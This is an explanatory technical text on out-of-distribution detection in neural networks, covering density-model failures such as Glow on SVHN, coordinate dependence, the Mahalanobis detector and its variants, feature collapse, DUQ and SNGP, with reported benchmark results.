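Glow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a vector z of the same length, and it assumes that z follows a simple Gaussian distribution. Its log density has two parts:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second part depends on how much the network stretches the space around x. The house numbers scored slightly lower than the photographs on the first part, as they should, and much higher on the second, which suggested that the second part was responsible for their higher densities. But the house numbers still got higher densities when Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally around every image.

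Their explanation is that the house numbers vary less. Expand the log density to second order around an average image x₀. If both datasets have that average, the first-order terms cancel, and the house numbers' advantage in expected log density is approximately

½ Tr[H(Σ_q − Σ_p)]

Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at x₀, and Σ_q and Σ_p are the covariance matrices of the house numbers and the photographs. For the constant-stretch Glow, the log density curves downwards away from x₀, so the dataset with less variance gets the higher average log density. The two datasets have similar averages, but the house numbers vary less, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as Nalisnick and colleagues put it. Summed over all pixels, the variances of the house numbers in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for the photographs.

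The effect can occur without a neural network. Suppose that the 3,072 values in a training image are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and that a new kind of image has the same means but variances of 0.8. Under a perfect model of the training data, the expected log density of each value is −½ log 2π minus half its variance. This is 0.1 higher per value for the new images, or about 307 higher per image. The model would therefore give them about e³⁰⁷ times the density of ordinary images.

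Experiments confirmed predictions that follow from this explanation. Moving every pixel towards mid-grey, which reduces an image's variance, raised the densities of both photographs and house numbers. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has higher variance than either dataset, and a Glow trained on it gave images from both datasets higher densities than ImageNet's own images. However, the expansion is accurate only near the average image, and the full calculation covers only the constant-stretch version of Glow.

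Nalisnick and colleagues also averaged the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models, and the gap hardly changed. This fits the explanation, because the sign of the gap in the constant-stretch version doesn't depend on the trained weights. But averaging hides any differences between the models, so it doesn't test disagreement. Choi and Jang, who independently found the same effect in 2018, proposed an ensemble with a different training objective and a different score as a remedy.

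Newer image generators can fail in a similar way. Li and colleagues scored images with a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet, using its training loss as a stand-in for density. This method detected images from iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, reasonably well but failed badly on pictures of textures. When the researchers added noise to the textures, the model could often reconstruct them accurately, although it had never trained on them.

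### Density is not a test of origin

A better density model need not be a better detector. If p(x) is the density of the training distribution, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

p(x|OOD) / p(x)

A density model supplies only the denominator. The numerator depends on where unfamiliar inputs come from, about which the training data contain no information.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a single variable. Familiar inputs follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The ratio of the OOD density to the familiar density is e^(2x−2), which rises with x. If both kinds of input are equally common, an input at 2 is about 7 times as likely to be OOD as familiar, while an input at −2 is about 400 times as likely to be familiar as OOD. The true density of familiar inputs is the same at both points, so a density threshold treats them alike.

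A detector that uses the true density as its score has an AUROC of 0.855, while the best possible detector, which ranks inputs by x, reaches 0.921. Li and colleagues point out that a model N(μ, 1) detects these OOD inputs best as μ goes to −∞, where it fits the training data infinitely badly. A model with μ = −2 already reaches 0.921 to three decimal places. But if the OOD inputs came from N(−2, 1), that model's AUROC would be 0.145, far worse than guessing.

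A model can also be accurate about details that don't matter. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that captures the frequency of every breed will then rate a typical dog as 100 times more unusual than a typical cat. This difference doesn't help detect other animals, so a cruder model that captures only how common dogs and cats are overall would be better for that purpose.

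The choice of coordinates is another problem. Suppose that the brightness x of the training photographs is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere. Another camera stores z = √x instead. When a change of variables stretches a region, the density there falls by the same factor:

p_Z(z) = p_X(x) / |dz/dx|

In this case the new density is 2√x. A dark photograph with x = 0.01 now has density 0.2, and a very bright one with x = 1 has density 2. The photographs have not changed and no information has been lost, but the dark one has become ten times "rarer" than the bright one.

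*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a suitable choice of coordinates can produce almost any ranking of the inputs by density, even with a perfect density model. In one dimension, for any continuous score s(x) that stays above some positive minimum, the new coordinate z = ∫ p(x)/s(x) dx has derivative p(x)/s(x), so the density in terms of z is exactly s(x). In more dimensions, it is enough to transform one coordinate this way.

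They also prove that choosing a standard distribution in advance does not help. Some networks, such as Glow, learn to map their data to a standard Gaussian. For any two points in two or more dimensions, some invertible map leaves this distribution unchanged but swaps the points' densities. *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives another example with ordinary Gaussians, in which a change of variables moves the anomalies out of low-density regions.

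A density threshold can flag the wrong pixels even with ordinary colour values. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people don't usually choose coordinates to fool a detector, but it is also rare to choose ones that suit it. In one of their examples, nearly all the pixels in an image are shades of black, about one in 1,000 is white, and about one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but the black ones are spread over a volume of colour space 1,000 times as large, so both have a density of about 0.001. The dark grey has a density of 0.0001, so the threshold flags only that colour.

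One proposed remedy is a typicality test, which checks whether an input's log density is close to the average for the training data, instead of whether it is high. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian lie about √3072 ≈ 55 units from the centre. The centre has the highest density, but samples almost never fall near it, and a typicality test flags it. Li and colleagues object that this result depends on measuring distance from the centre. If the test used the average of the 3,072 coordinates, which is near 0 for almost every sample, the centre would look typical.

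Another possible explanation for the house numbers' high densities is that the models' estimates are wrong. If a house number could never occur in the distribution that CIFAR-10 comes from, a perfect model would give it zero density, and the high densities Glow gives would be errors. Le Lan and Dinh reply that even slight Gaussian noise in the images would make the two distributions overlap. Both explanations can be partly true. Better estimates might well solve the problem for house numbers, but the Gaussian with smaller variance shows that they can't solve it in every case.

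Scoring inputs by the ratio of two densities avoids the problem with coordinates, because a change of variables multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone has to choose the second density, which amounts to guessing what anomalies look like.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Density detection became much more successful when researchers applied it to a classifier's features instead of to pixels. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that works with any trained classifier:

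1. Run the training images through the network and record the features f(x) of each one.
2. For each class c, average the features to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences.
4. For a new input, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(f(x) − μ_c) to every class mean. The smallest is the novelty score.

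This amounts to a density model in which the features of each class follow a Gaussian, and all the Gaussians have the same shape. If features are distributed this way, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a network's usual output layer computes, so Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network's features might be distributed this way too. The inference is weak, since the same output layer can work well on features with other shapes. But they also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the network's own output, which is some evidence that the model is reasonable.

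Two extra steps improved the results. The first changes the input slightly in the direction that reduces its distance to the nearest class, then measures the distance again. This widened the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The second adds up scores from several layers of the network, weighted by a small classifier trained on validation examples.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers. The basic version had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.899 for a detector that used the classifier's confidence. Changing the input raised the basic version's AUROC to 0.983, and also using features from earlier layers raised it to 0.991. This was an impressive result on a standard test in 2018. Researchers have since moved to harder benchmarks, and most later work uses only the features just before the output.

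The Mahalanobis detector depends less on the choice of coordinates than pixel density does. Any invertible linear transformation of the features changes Σ to match, so all the distances stay the same. A non-linear transformation can still change the ranking.

### Directions that classification ignores

The covariance matrix strongly affects which inputs the detector flags. For example, a network might have only two features, which vary independently within each class with variances of 100 and 0.01. A shift of 10 from the class mean in the first feature adds 10²/100 = 1 to the squared distance, while a shift of 1 in the second adds 1²/0.01 = 100. The smaller shift adds a hundred times as much because it is ten standard deviations and the larger shift is only one.

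Now suppose that there are two equally common classes, with means at (−20, 0) and (20, 0). Only the first feature separates them, and the second might be something like a slight colour tint. Consider two inputs:

- (0, 0) lies halfway between the classes. The Gaussian model gives even odds, and the squared distance to either mean is 20²/100 = 4.
- (20, 1) has the usual first feature for the second class but an unusual tint. The model is as confident as it would be at the class mean, with odds of about 3,000 to 1, but the squared distance is 100.

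A threshold of about 6 would accept 95% of ordinary inputs. It would also accept the input that the model can't classify and flag the one that the model classifies with great confidence.

Real networks behave in much the same way, as Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, discovered. They used the fact that the squared distance is a sum over the principal components of the features, which are uncorrelated directions in order of decreasing variance. If yᵢ is the input's displacement from the mean along direction i and λᵢ is the variance along it, the squared distance is

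y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N

It is therefore easy to leave out some of the directions and see what happens.

Their network had 512 features and was trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier using only the top 9 components was 94.1% accurate, exactly as accurate as one using all 512. With the other 503 components, accuracy fell to 20.5%, where guessing would give 10%. Detection of house numbers depended on the opposite directions:

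| Components in the distance | AUROC for house numbers |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 0.939 |
| Top 9 | 0.881 |
| Other 503 | 0.941 |

A detector that used only the directions that were nearly useless for classification did as well as the full detector. House numbers varied more than the training images along these directions, and dividing by a small variance magnifies the difference.

Class labels did not matter much either. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class means with a single mean for the whole training set and computed the covariance around it. This version also scored 0.939. So Lee and colleagues had a good detector, but their explanation for it, based on the classifier's confidence, was probably wrong. Combining the distance with ODIN, a confidence-based detector, improved the results further, as one would expect if the two use different information.

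As with the taxi fares, this label-free distance ranks inputs in the same order as disagreement among linear rules, as long as the rules include an unknown constant term and the prior is very broad. Like the waiting time, the tint in the two-feature example hardly varies in the training data, so its weight is uncertain.

So the detector has good reason to flag the unusual tint, because the data don't rule out that the label depends on it. But if the label doesn't depend on tint, the flag is a false alarm, and the distance is the same in both cases. A new camera or a change of lighting could move every image along a low-variance direction without changing any correct label. A designer could avoid these false alarms by making the detector ignore such directions, but for the CIFAR-10 network, the detector would then lose much of its ability to detect house numbers.

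Low-variance directions do not always help, even for finding new classes. Li and colleagues built the Gaussian model from the features of an ImageNet classifier, then gradually replaced Σ with the identity matrix, which removes the extra weight on those directions. As they did so, the model fitted the familiar features steadily less well but became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes that the classifier had not trained on. In other experiments on ImageNet classifiers, Li and colleagues confirm that the useful directions depend on the OOD inputs.

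### Three repairs

*Relative Mahalanobis*, which Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, corrects an input's distance from the nearest class. It fits a second Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance under this Gaussian from the class distance. The result is a density ratio with the whole training set as the background.

In the two-feature example, the overall variance of the first feature is 500, because the class means are 20 units on either side of the centre. The second feature still has a variance of 0.01. The table shows the effect of subtraction and the variance of the distances to the two classes, which a more recent method uses.

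| Features | Distance to nearest class | Relative distance | Variance of class distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0), a class mean | 0 | −0.8 | 64 |
| (0, 0), halfway | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| (20, 1), unusual tint | 100 | −0.8 | 64 |

The tint adds 100 to both distances, so it cancels out in their difference. Relative Mahalanobis therefore flags the halfway input but treats the tinted one as ordinary. This is ideal if the tint is irrelevant, but if house numbers differed from photographs only in such a direction, relative Mahalanobis would miss them. In practice the gains are uneven. Li and colleagues found that for vision transformers, a common type of image network, relative Mahalanobis gave little improvement over the plain distance and sometimes did worse.

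*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) deals with the assumption that each class is Gaussian with the same covariance. Müller and Hein noticed that the plain detector works well with some networks and badly with others that classify just as accurately. When the threshold accepted 95% of ordinary images, the detector missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a set of pictures of unfamiliar classes, using a network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. It missed only 31.3% using another network with 84.5% accuracy.

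The difference came from the length of the feature vectors. In a Gaussian with about 1,000 dimensions, samples from one class should have nearly equal lengths. In the networks where the detector did badly, the lengths varied widely within and between classes. Inputs with short feature vectors got low novelty scores whether or not they were familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which explains why the detector sometimes missed even these.

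The repair is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, covariance and distances. For the network that missed 58.2% of NINCO, this cut the misses to 31.3%. In Müller and Hein's 17 tests with simple artificial images, three networks that had failed 5, 10 and 14 tests failed none after normalization. Normalization made little difference, or slightly worsened detection, when the lengths were already well behaved. It is a non-linear change of coordinates, so its success supports Le Lan and Dinh's point that the choice of representation can decide whether a density detector works.

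*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses the distances to all class means, not just the nearest. Kim and Yoon observed that a familiar input is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while the distances for an OOD input are more even. Their method therefore subtracts a multiple of the variance of these distances from the Mahalanobis++ novelty score.

They explain the pattern with neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained classifier to gather each class tightly around its mean and to space the means equally. If there are C classes with means a distance K apart, an input at one mean has squared distance 0 to that mean and K² to each of the others. The variance of these squared distances is (C − 1)K⁴/C², and under neural collapse most OOD inputs have a lower variance. Spacing C class means equally requires at least C − 1 feature dimensions. The transformer ViT-B has 768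 features for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, too few to space the means equally, and adding the variance improved its AUROC by only 0.003, compared with 0.012 for each of the other two networks tested.

The variance, like relative Mahalanobis, ignores the tint in the two-feature example, so it adds information about the classes to a distance that mostly lacks such information. The variance isn't a replacement for the distance, because its AUROC was only 0.599 on its own.

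The table compares the methods on ImageNet. Misses are the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when set to accept 95% of ordinary images. The two studies used different networks, so figures can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Misses, 44 networks (Müller and Hein) | Misses, 3 networks (Kim and Yoon) | AUROC, 3 networks (Kim and Yoon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 62.9% | 0.802 |
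| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | – | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis with normalized features | 38.9% | – | – |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 47.4% | 0.878 |
| MahaVar | – | 44.7% | 0.886 |

Normalization accounts for most of the improvement. The variance term helps less, and tuning its weight requires a validation set that includes OOD images, which a real system may not have. If the weight is too large, performance falls below that of Mahalanobis++.

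The averages also don't show how much results differ between kinds of OOD image. MahaVar missed 16% of the iNaturalist images but 76% of those in SSB-Hard, whose classes are much closer to ImageNet's. A likely reason is that a classifier doesn't need features that separate a new class from a similar familiar one. If it gives both nearly the same features, a problem called feature collapse, they can't be distinguished by any distance between features.

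## Two half-moons: feature collapse and spectral-normalized Gaussian processes

"Two moons" is a small artificial dataset for seeing how a classifier behaves away from its training data. Each input is a point in the plane, so a single picture can show a network's confidence everywhere. The two classes form crescents that face opposite ways, with a tip of each reaching into the hollow of the other. Small networks learn to separate them almost perfectly.

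An ordinary network is uncertain in a narrow band between the moons and nearly certain everywhere else, even very far from both. This happens because of how a classifier computes its confidence. It turns an input x into features h(x), takes a weighted sum of them called the logit, and converts the logit to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). The decision boundary is the set of inputs whose logit is zero. Suppose the logit's magnitude is three times the input's distance from the boundary. At a distance of 1, the predicted class has a probability of 95%. At a distance of 10, its probability falls short of 100% by about one part in ten trillion, whether or not any training point is nearby.

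Overconfidence usually gets worse farther from the data. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so a straight line leading away from the data eventually stays within one piece, where the logit changes at a constant rate. Unless that rate is zero, the confidence tends to 100%.

Training several networks doesn't help much here. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, trained ten 12-layer networks on 500 points from each moon. Their average prediction was uncertain near the boundary but confident about a separate cluster of points left out of training. An average can only be that confident if nearly all the networks agree, so a detector based on their disagreement would miss the cluster. A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, applied directly to the points, was uncertain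 there. Some functions therefore fit both moons but label the cluster differently than the ten networks did.

### A variable that leaves no trace

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, describe an even simpler problem. The two input variables, x₁ and x₂, are both drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. No classifier can do better than predicting the sign of x₁, so a network can keep x₁ as its only feature without losing accuracy.

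For the input (1, 1000), this network's feature is 1, the same as for (1, 0), even though the second value is a thousand standard deviations from anything in training. A Mahalanobis detector applied to the raw inputs would compute squared distances of 1,000,001 and 1, but applied to the feature it computes 1 for both. Because the two inputs have the same feature, no detector that uses only the feature can tell them apart.

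This is an extreme case of feature collapse, and real networks rarely lose a variable so completely. Liu and his co-authors suggest that training pushes logits to large values by stretching the directions that separate the classes, which leaves variation in the other directions relatively tiny. That fits Kamoi and Kobayashi's finding that 503 directions with almost no use for classification could still be used to detect images of house numbers. But nothing in the training objective preserves this remaining variation, so a detector can't count on it being there.

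### DUQ: distances to class centres

Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed a method called deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which replaces the usual output layer with distances. Each class c has a centroid e_c, which is a running average of the transformed features of its training examples. For an input x with features f(x), the network computes

K_c(x) = exp(−|W_c f(x) − e_c|² / 2nσ²)

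where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of the centroid vector and σ is a length scale. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c. Ordinary class probabilities have to add up to 1, but these values can all be near zero at once, which means that the input resembles none of the classes.

Distance to a centroid is no use if the features have collapsed, so DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

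λ(|∇ₓ Σ_c K_c|² − 1)²

The gradient ∇ₓ measures how fast the sum of the K_c changes with the input. The penalty discourages both large gradients, which make a network erratic, and small ones, which make it insensitive. On the two moons dataset, DUQ was certain only on the moons. The result was much worse with no penalty or with a penalty on large gradients only.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues say they can't fully explain why this works, because the penalty doesn't enforce sensitivity in directions at right angles to the gradient. If the sum of the K_c is locally equal to x₁ plus a constant, its gradient is (1, 0), which has length 1 and incurs no penalty, even though the sum doesn't depend on x₂ there.

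DUQ was also hard to train on larger problems. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, a 2022 paper that used DUQ as a baseline, reports that it failed to reach reasonable quality with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 (a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10) and on ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the gradient penalty. DUQ did train after careful tuning and a switch to spectral normalization, which SNGP uses.

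### The minimax argument for distance

SNGP stands for spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process. Liu and colleagues derive it from an argument about worst cases. Let π be the probability that an input x belongs to the training domain. The true probabilities of the labels are then a mixture:

p\*(y|x) = π · p\*(y|x, inside) + (1 − π) · p\*(y|x, outside)

Training data give information about only the first part. For the second, the argument uses an imagined opponent, "nature", who sees the prediction and then picks the label probabilities that make it perform worst.

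The Brier score measures how bad a prediction is. If the model gives class j probability pⱼ and the true class is k, the score is

Σⱼ pⱼ² − 2p_k + 1

In the worst case, the true class is the one with the smallest predicted probability. With K classes, spreading the probability evenly gives a score of 1 − 1/K whichever class is true. No other prediction has as good a worst case, because the sum of the squared probabilities is at least 1/K and the smallest probability is at most 1/K. With two classes, an even prediction scores 0.5, while a 99% prediction scores 1.96 if it is wrong.

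The best overall prediction is therefore

p(y|x) = π · p_model(y|x) + (1 − π)/K

If the model assigns a class 99% probability, the result is 94% when π is 0.9 and 55% when π is 0.1. Liu and colleagues conclude that good uncertainty estimates require a distance-aware model, one whose estimated uncertainty grows with an input's distance from the training data.

The weak step in the argument is letting nature choose the labels freely, whereas an adversary in the KWIK framework chooses only the inputs. For the Soviet tank in the desert, an opponent restricted to the tank-type rule or the brightness rule would have to answer "Soviet", so the best prediction would be "Soviet" with certainty. Because nature can also answer "US", the minimax solution is even odds. The argument ignores everything the plausible models agree on, and would also ignore their agreement on the price of the 100 km taxi ride.

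In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, an expanded version of the work, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) concede part of this in a footnote. They call the uniform answer conservative and note that a non-uniform prediction is still sensible when a classifier that knows trucks is shown a pickup truck. The argument for a uniform answer works much better when a classifier of cats and dogs is shown an airplane, since neither label is right. In their image experiments, they test detection only on new datasets or new classes.

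The π in the mixture formula is also different from distance. It is the probability that an input belongs to the training domain, and Li, Lu and colleagues argued that this is not the same as how far away the input is. The formal definition of distance awareness adds to the difference because it uses the average distance to the training inputs. For points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average distance is 1 from the empty centre but about 1.27 from a point on the circle. Taken literally, the definition requires the model to be more certain in the hole than on the data, unless its uncertainty falls with average distance everywhere. An RBF Gaussian process is uncertain in such holes, as D'Angelo and Henning's rings showed, so it doesn't satisfy the definition as written.

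### Keeping distances through the layers

SNGP makes two changes to an ordinary network. It replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on distances between features. It also tries to stop the earlier layers from destroying the distances between inputs. The condition for this is that the feature map h be bi-Lipschitz, so that there are constants 0 < L₁ < L₂ with

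L₁|x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂|x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. The upper bound stops tiny changes in the input from having huge effects. The lower bound rules out feature collapse. The network that keeps only x₁ fails it, because (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart and their features are the same.

Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. A block computes x + g(x), where g is called the branch. Suppose that the branch is c-Lipschitz, with c below 1. For two inputs, the outputs of the block differ by

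(x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′))

The second bracket has length at most c|x − x′|, so it can cancel at most that much of the first. The outputs are therefore at least (1 − c)|x − x′| apart and, by the same reasoning, at most (1 + c)|x − x′| apart. Each further block multiplies the lower bound by another factor of 1 − c and the upper bound by another factor of 1 + c.

Spectral normalization is a way to control c. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If the branch applies W and then an activation function that doesn't stretch distances, its Lipschitz constant is at most this norm. After each training step, the algorithm estimates the norm and, if it exceeds a chosen bound c, multiplies W by c divided by the norm. For example, if W triples lengths in one direction and halves them in another, its norm is 3. With c = 0.9, the algorithm multiplies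 W by 0.3, and the two factors become 0.9 and 0.15.

The guarantee is weak even when it holds. With c = 0.9, each block preserves at least 0.1 of every distance, so ten blocks preserve at least 0.1¹⁰, or one ten-billionth. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1000) could end up 0.0000001 apart, while the upper bound allows other differences to grow by a factor of 1.9¹⁰ ≈ 613. To guarantee that half of every distance survives ten blocks, c would have to be about 0.067, which would severely limit what the branches can do. A trained network may preserve far more than these worst cases, but the bound wouldn't explain why.

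In practice, the bound is often too loose for the guarantee to apply. Liu and colleagues used c = 6 for their image network, which gives a lower bound of 1 − 6 = −5 per block. This rules nothing out, because distances are never negative. For example, a branch that outputs (0, −x₂) is well within the limit, and its block turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, 0), discarding x₂. Liu and colleagues chose the looser bound because tight ones hurt the accuracy of convolutional networks. They also note that the method controls the norm of a convolution only imprecisely, that other parts of the network rescale it, and that some other mechanism might be at work.

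The proof also assumes that features have as many dimensions as inputs, but the image version of SNGP maps 3,072 input values to 128 projected features. Any continuous map to fewer dimensions sends some different inputs to the same point. SNGP's map could still keep natural images apart, since they fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

An alternative is to build a network whose bi-Lipschitz constants are explicit settings. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) does this and uses the network in DUQ in place of the gradient penalty. That would repair the guarantee, but someone still has to decide how sensitive the network should be and to what.

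For text as well as images, surface distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Adding "not" to a sentence, for example, changes one word but reverses its meaning. Liu and colleagues proved in 2022 that bounds on surface distance imply bounds on meaningful distance, but the implied bounds loosen in proportion to the mismatch between the two distances, so they offer little protection when the mismatch is large.

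### The Gaussian process layer

An exact Gaussian process is too slow for a large dataset. With N training inputs, it must invert an N × N matrix, which takes on the order of N³ steps, or about 10¹⁴ for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. An exact Gaussian process also has no simple formula for classification. SNGP uses a separate approximation for each problem.

The first is random Fourier features. SNGP draws a matrix W with standard Gaussian entries and a vector b with entries spread evenly between 0 and 2π, and then never changes them. For features h, it computes D new ones:

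φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

The dot product φ(h)·φ(h′) is then an average of D terms of the form 2 cos A cos B, where A and B are the angles for the two inputs. Each term equals cos(A − B) + cos(A + B). The second cosine averages to zero because b is random, and the first averages to exp(−|h − h′|²/2), the RBF kernel. With D = 1,024, the random error in each similarity is about 0.03.

A Gaussian process with this kernel is a Bayesian linear model in φ, like the one for taxi fares. The logit is φ·β, and the weights β have a Gaussian prior with variance 1. SNGP finds the best weights β̂ by ordinary training, together with the rest of the network.

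The second approximation, named after Laplace, replaces the true posterior with a Gaussian centred on β̂ that has the same curvature there. For a yes-or-no label, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logit is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. Adding up the training examples gives the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) φᵢφᵢᵀ

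This has the same form as the matrix A for taxi fares, except that pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) replaces 1/σ². Computing it takes a single pass through the training data at the end of training. The variance of the logit at a new input is then φᵀΣφ, so, like any Gaussian process variance, it does not depend on the labels, except through these weights and the learned features.

Because of the weights, the variance can be high even where there are many training examples, if the network is very confident about them. Suppose that 1,000 training examples share the same features, with φ·φ = 1, so the variance at that point is 1/(1 + 1000·p(1 − p)). If the network gives them a probability of 99%, the variance is 0.09, compared with about 1 far from the data. But if training continues until the probability is 99.99%, the variance rises to 0.91, which is almost as high as it would be with no examples nearby.

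To make a prediction, SNGP divides the logit by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance and π is now the usual constant, and converts the result to a probability. This correction is small. Even at v = 1, the divisor is only 1.18, which reduces a logit of 5 to 4.2 and a probability of 99.3% to 98.6%. Most of the shift towards 50% must come from the logit itself, which an RBF layer pulls towards zero far from the data. Liu and colleagues added an adjustable scale for the variance in 2022.

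### Results on pictures, requests and bacteria

On two moons, SNGP's uncertainty looked much like that of a Gaussian process applied directly to the points. Without spectral normalization, the uncertainty of a network with the Gaussian process layer still followed the decision boundary closely. The main figure in the 2020 paper slightly favors SNGP because it shows variance for SNGP but predicted probability for the ensemble. When Liu and colleagues plotted probabilities for all the methods, SNGP's uncertainty also depended more on the decision boundary.

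The larger tests date from when Wide ResNet and BERT were standard networks for images and text. In CLINC, a chatbot with 150 services has to recognize requests that belong to none of them. In the bacteria test, a classifier trained on genetic sequences from 10 classes has to detect 60 classes that scientists discovered later. The table gives the 2022 paper's AUROC for detecting the unfamiliar inputs.

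| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CLINC | Bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.946 | 0.799 | 0.897 | 0.640 |
| Spectral normalization only | 0.945 | 0.798 | 0.922 | 0.658 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 0.964 | 0.835 | 0.941 | 0.654 |
| SNGP (both) | 0.960 | 0.846 | 0.969 | 0.672 |
| Deep ensemble of ten | 0.947 | 0.812 | 0.964 | 0.671 |
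| Ensemble of SNGPs | 0.967 | 0.838 | 0.973 | 0.687 |

SNGP did about as well as a deep ensemble or better on all four tests, and it needed much less computation. In the 2020 measurements, it took 17 milliseconds per CLINC sentence, compared with 84 for the ensemble. It also made the network's stated confidence more realistic, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 0.107 to 0.030. The ensemble kept a clear advantage when the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, scoring 0.914 to SNGP's 0.902 when a network trained on CIFAR-10 was shown CIFAR-100 images.

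However, the table gives little support to the theory about preserving distances. On CIFAR-10, spectral normalization did not improve on the Gaussian process layer alone, and on CIFAR-100 the gain was within the margin of error. The gain on CLINC was clearer, but for that experiment Liu and colleagues describe normalizing only one dense layer near BERT's output, with a bound of 0.95, because they thought the pretrained layers already preserved distance well enough. In a dense layer without a residual connection, spectral normalization limits how much the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs but doesn't stop it from shrinking that difference to nothing.

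SNGP's success also depended partly on the detection score. The usual score is the highest class probability, which does not measure the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10 and 5 give the same probabilities as logits of 5 and 0, although the second pair is closer to the zeros that an RBF layer produces far from the data. A score that uses the size of the logits raised SNGP's AUROC for house numbers from 0.960 to 0.984.

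### What prevents collapse

Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, tested the parts of such methods separately. They used DUE, which like SNGP places a Gaussian process on a network's features, and NatPN, which estimates the density of the features. Both compute uncertainty in one pass through one network. The study did not test SNGP itself.

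For a simple test of collapse, they trained networks on two clusters of points that differed only in horizontal position, and compared three designs: no residual connections, residual connections, and residual connections with spectral normalization. The residual connections accounted for most of the reduction in collapse. With a loose spectral bound, the third design behaved like the second. This makes sense because an ordinary layer loses the vertical coordinate, x₂, if it gives x₂ zero weight, whereas a residual block passes x₂ on unless its branch learns to subtract it. Wide ResNet already has residual connections, which may be why spectral normalization added so little on CIFAR-10.

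Charpentier and colleagues also tried to prevent feature collapse by making the network reconstruct its input from its features. This failed, and in the simple test the two dimensions still collapsed into one.

Preventing collapse had mixed results. The bi-Lipschitz constraint could improve detection on easy datasets such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but had no significant effect on CIFAR-100 or on Camelyon, a set of microscope images of lymph-node tissue. It also made the networks less accurate on shifted versions of familiar inputs. For example, a network trained on grey digits did worse on coloured ones if the constraint forced it to represent colour, which is irrelevant to identifying the digit.

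Feature quality mattered much more. For DUE on CIFAR-100, pretraining the network on ImageNet raised the average AUROC on five unfamiliar datasets from 0.800 to 0.902. Changing the kernel of the Gaussian process moved the average by less than 0.005. A network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object has features for many differences that CIFAR-100's labels don't require.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) recommends single-network methods when speed is critical, but repeats a warning that their reliability depends heavily on architecture and training. It adds that SNGP and its relatives can't represent epistemic uncertainty with several separate peaks. In the tank story, one peak would be networks that rely on the tank and another would be networks that rely on the brightness. SNGP has one set of features and a single Gaussian over the final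 weights. If those features capture only brightness, no setting of the final weights can recover information about the tank.

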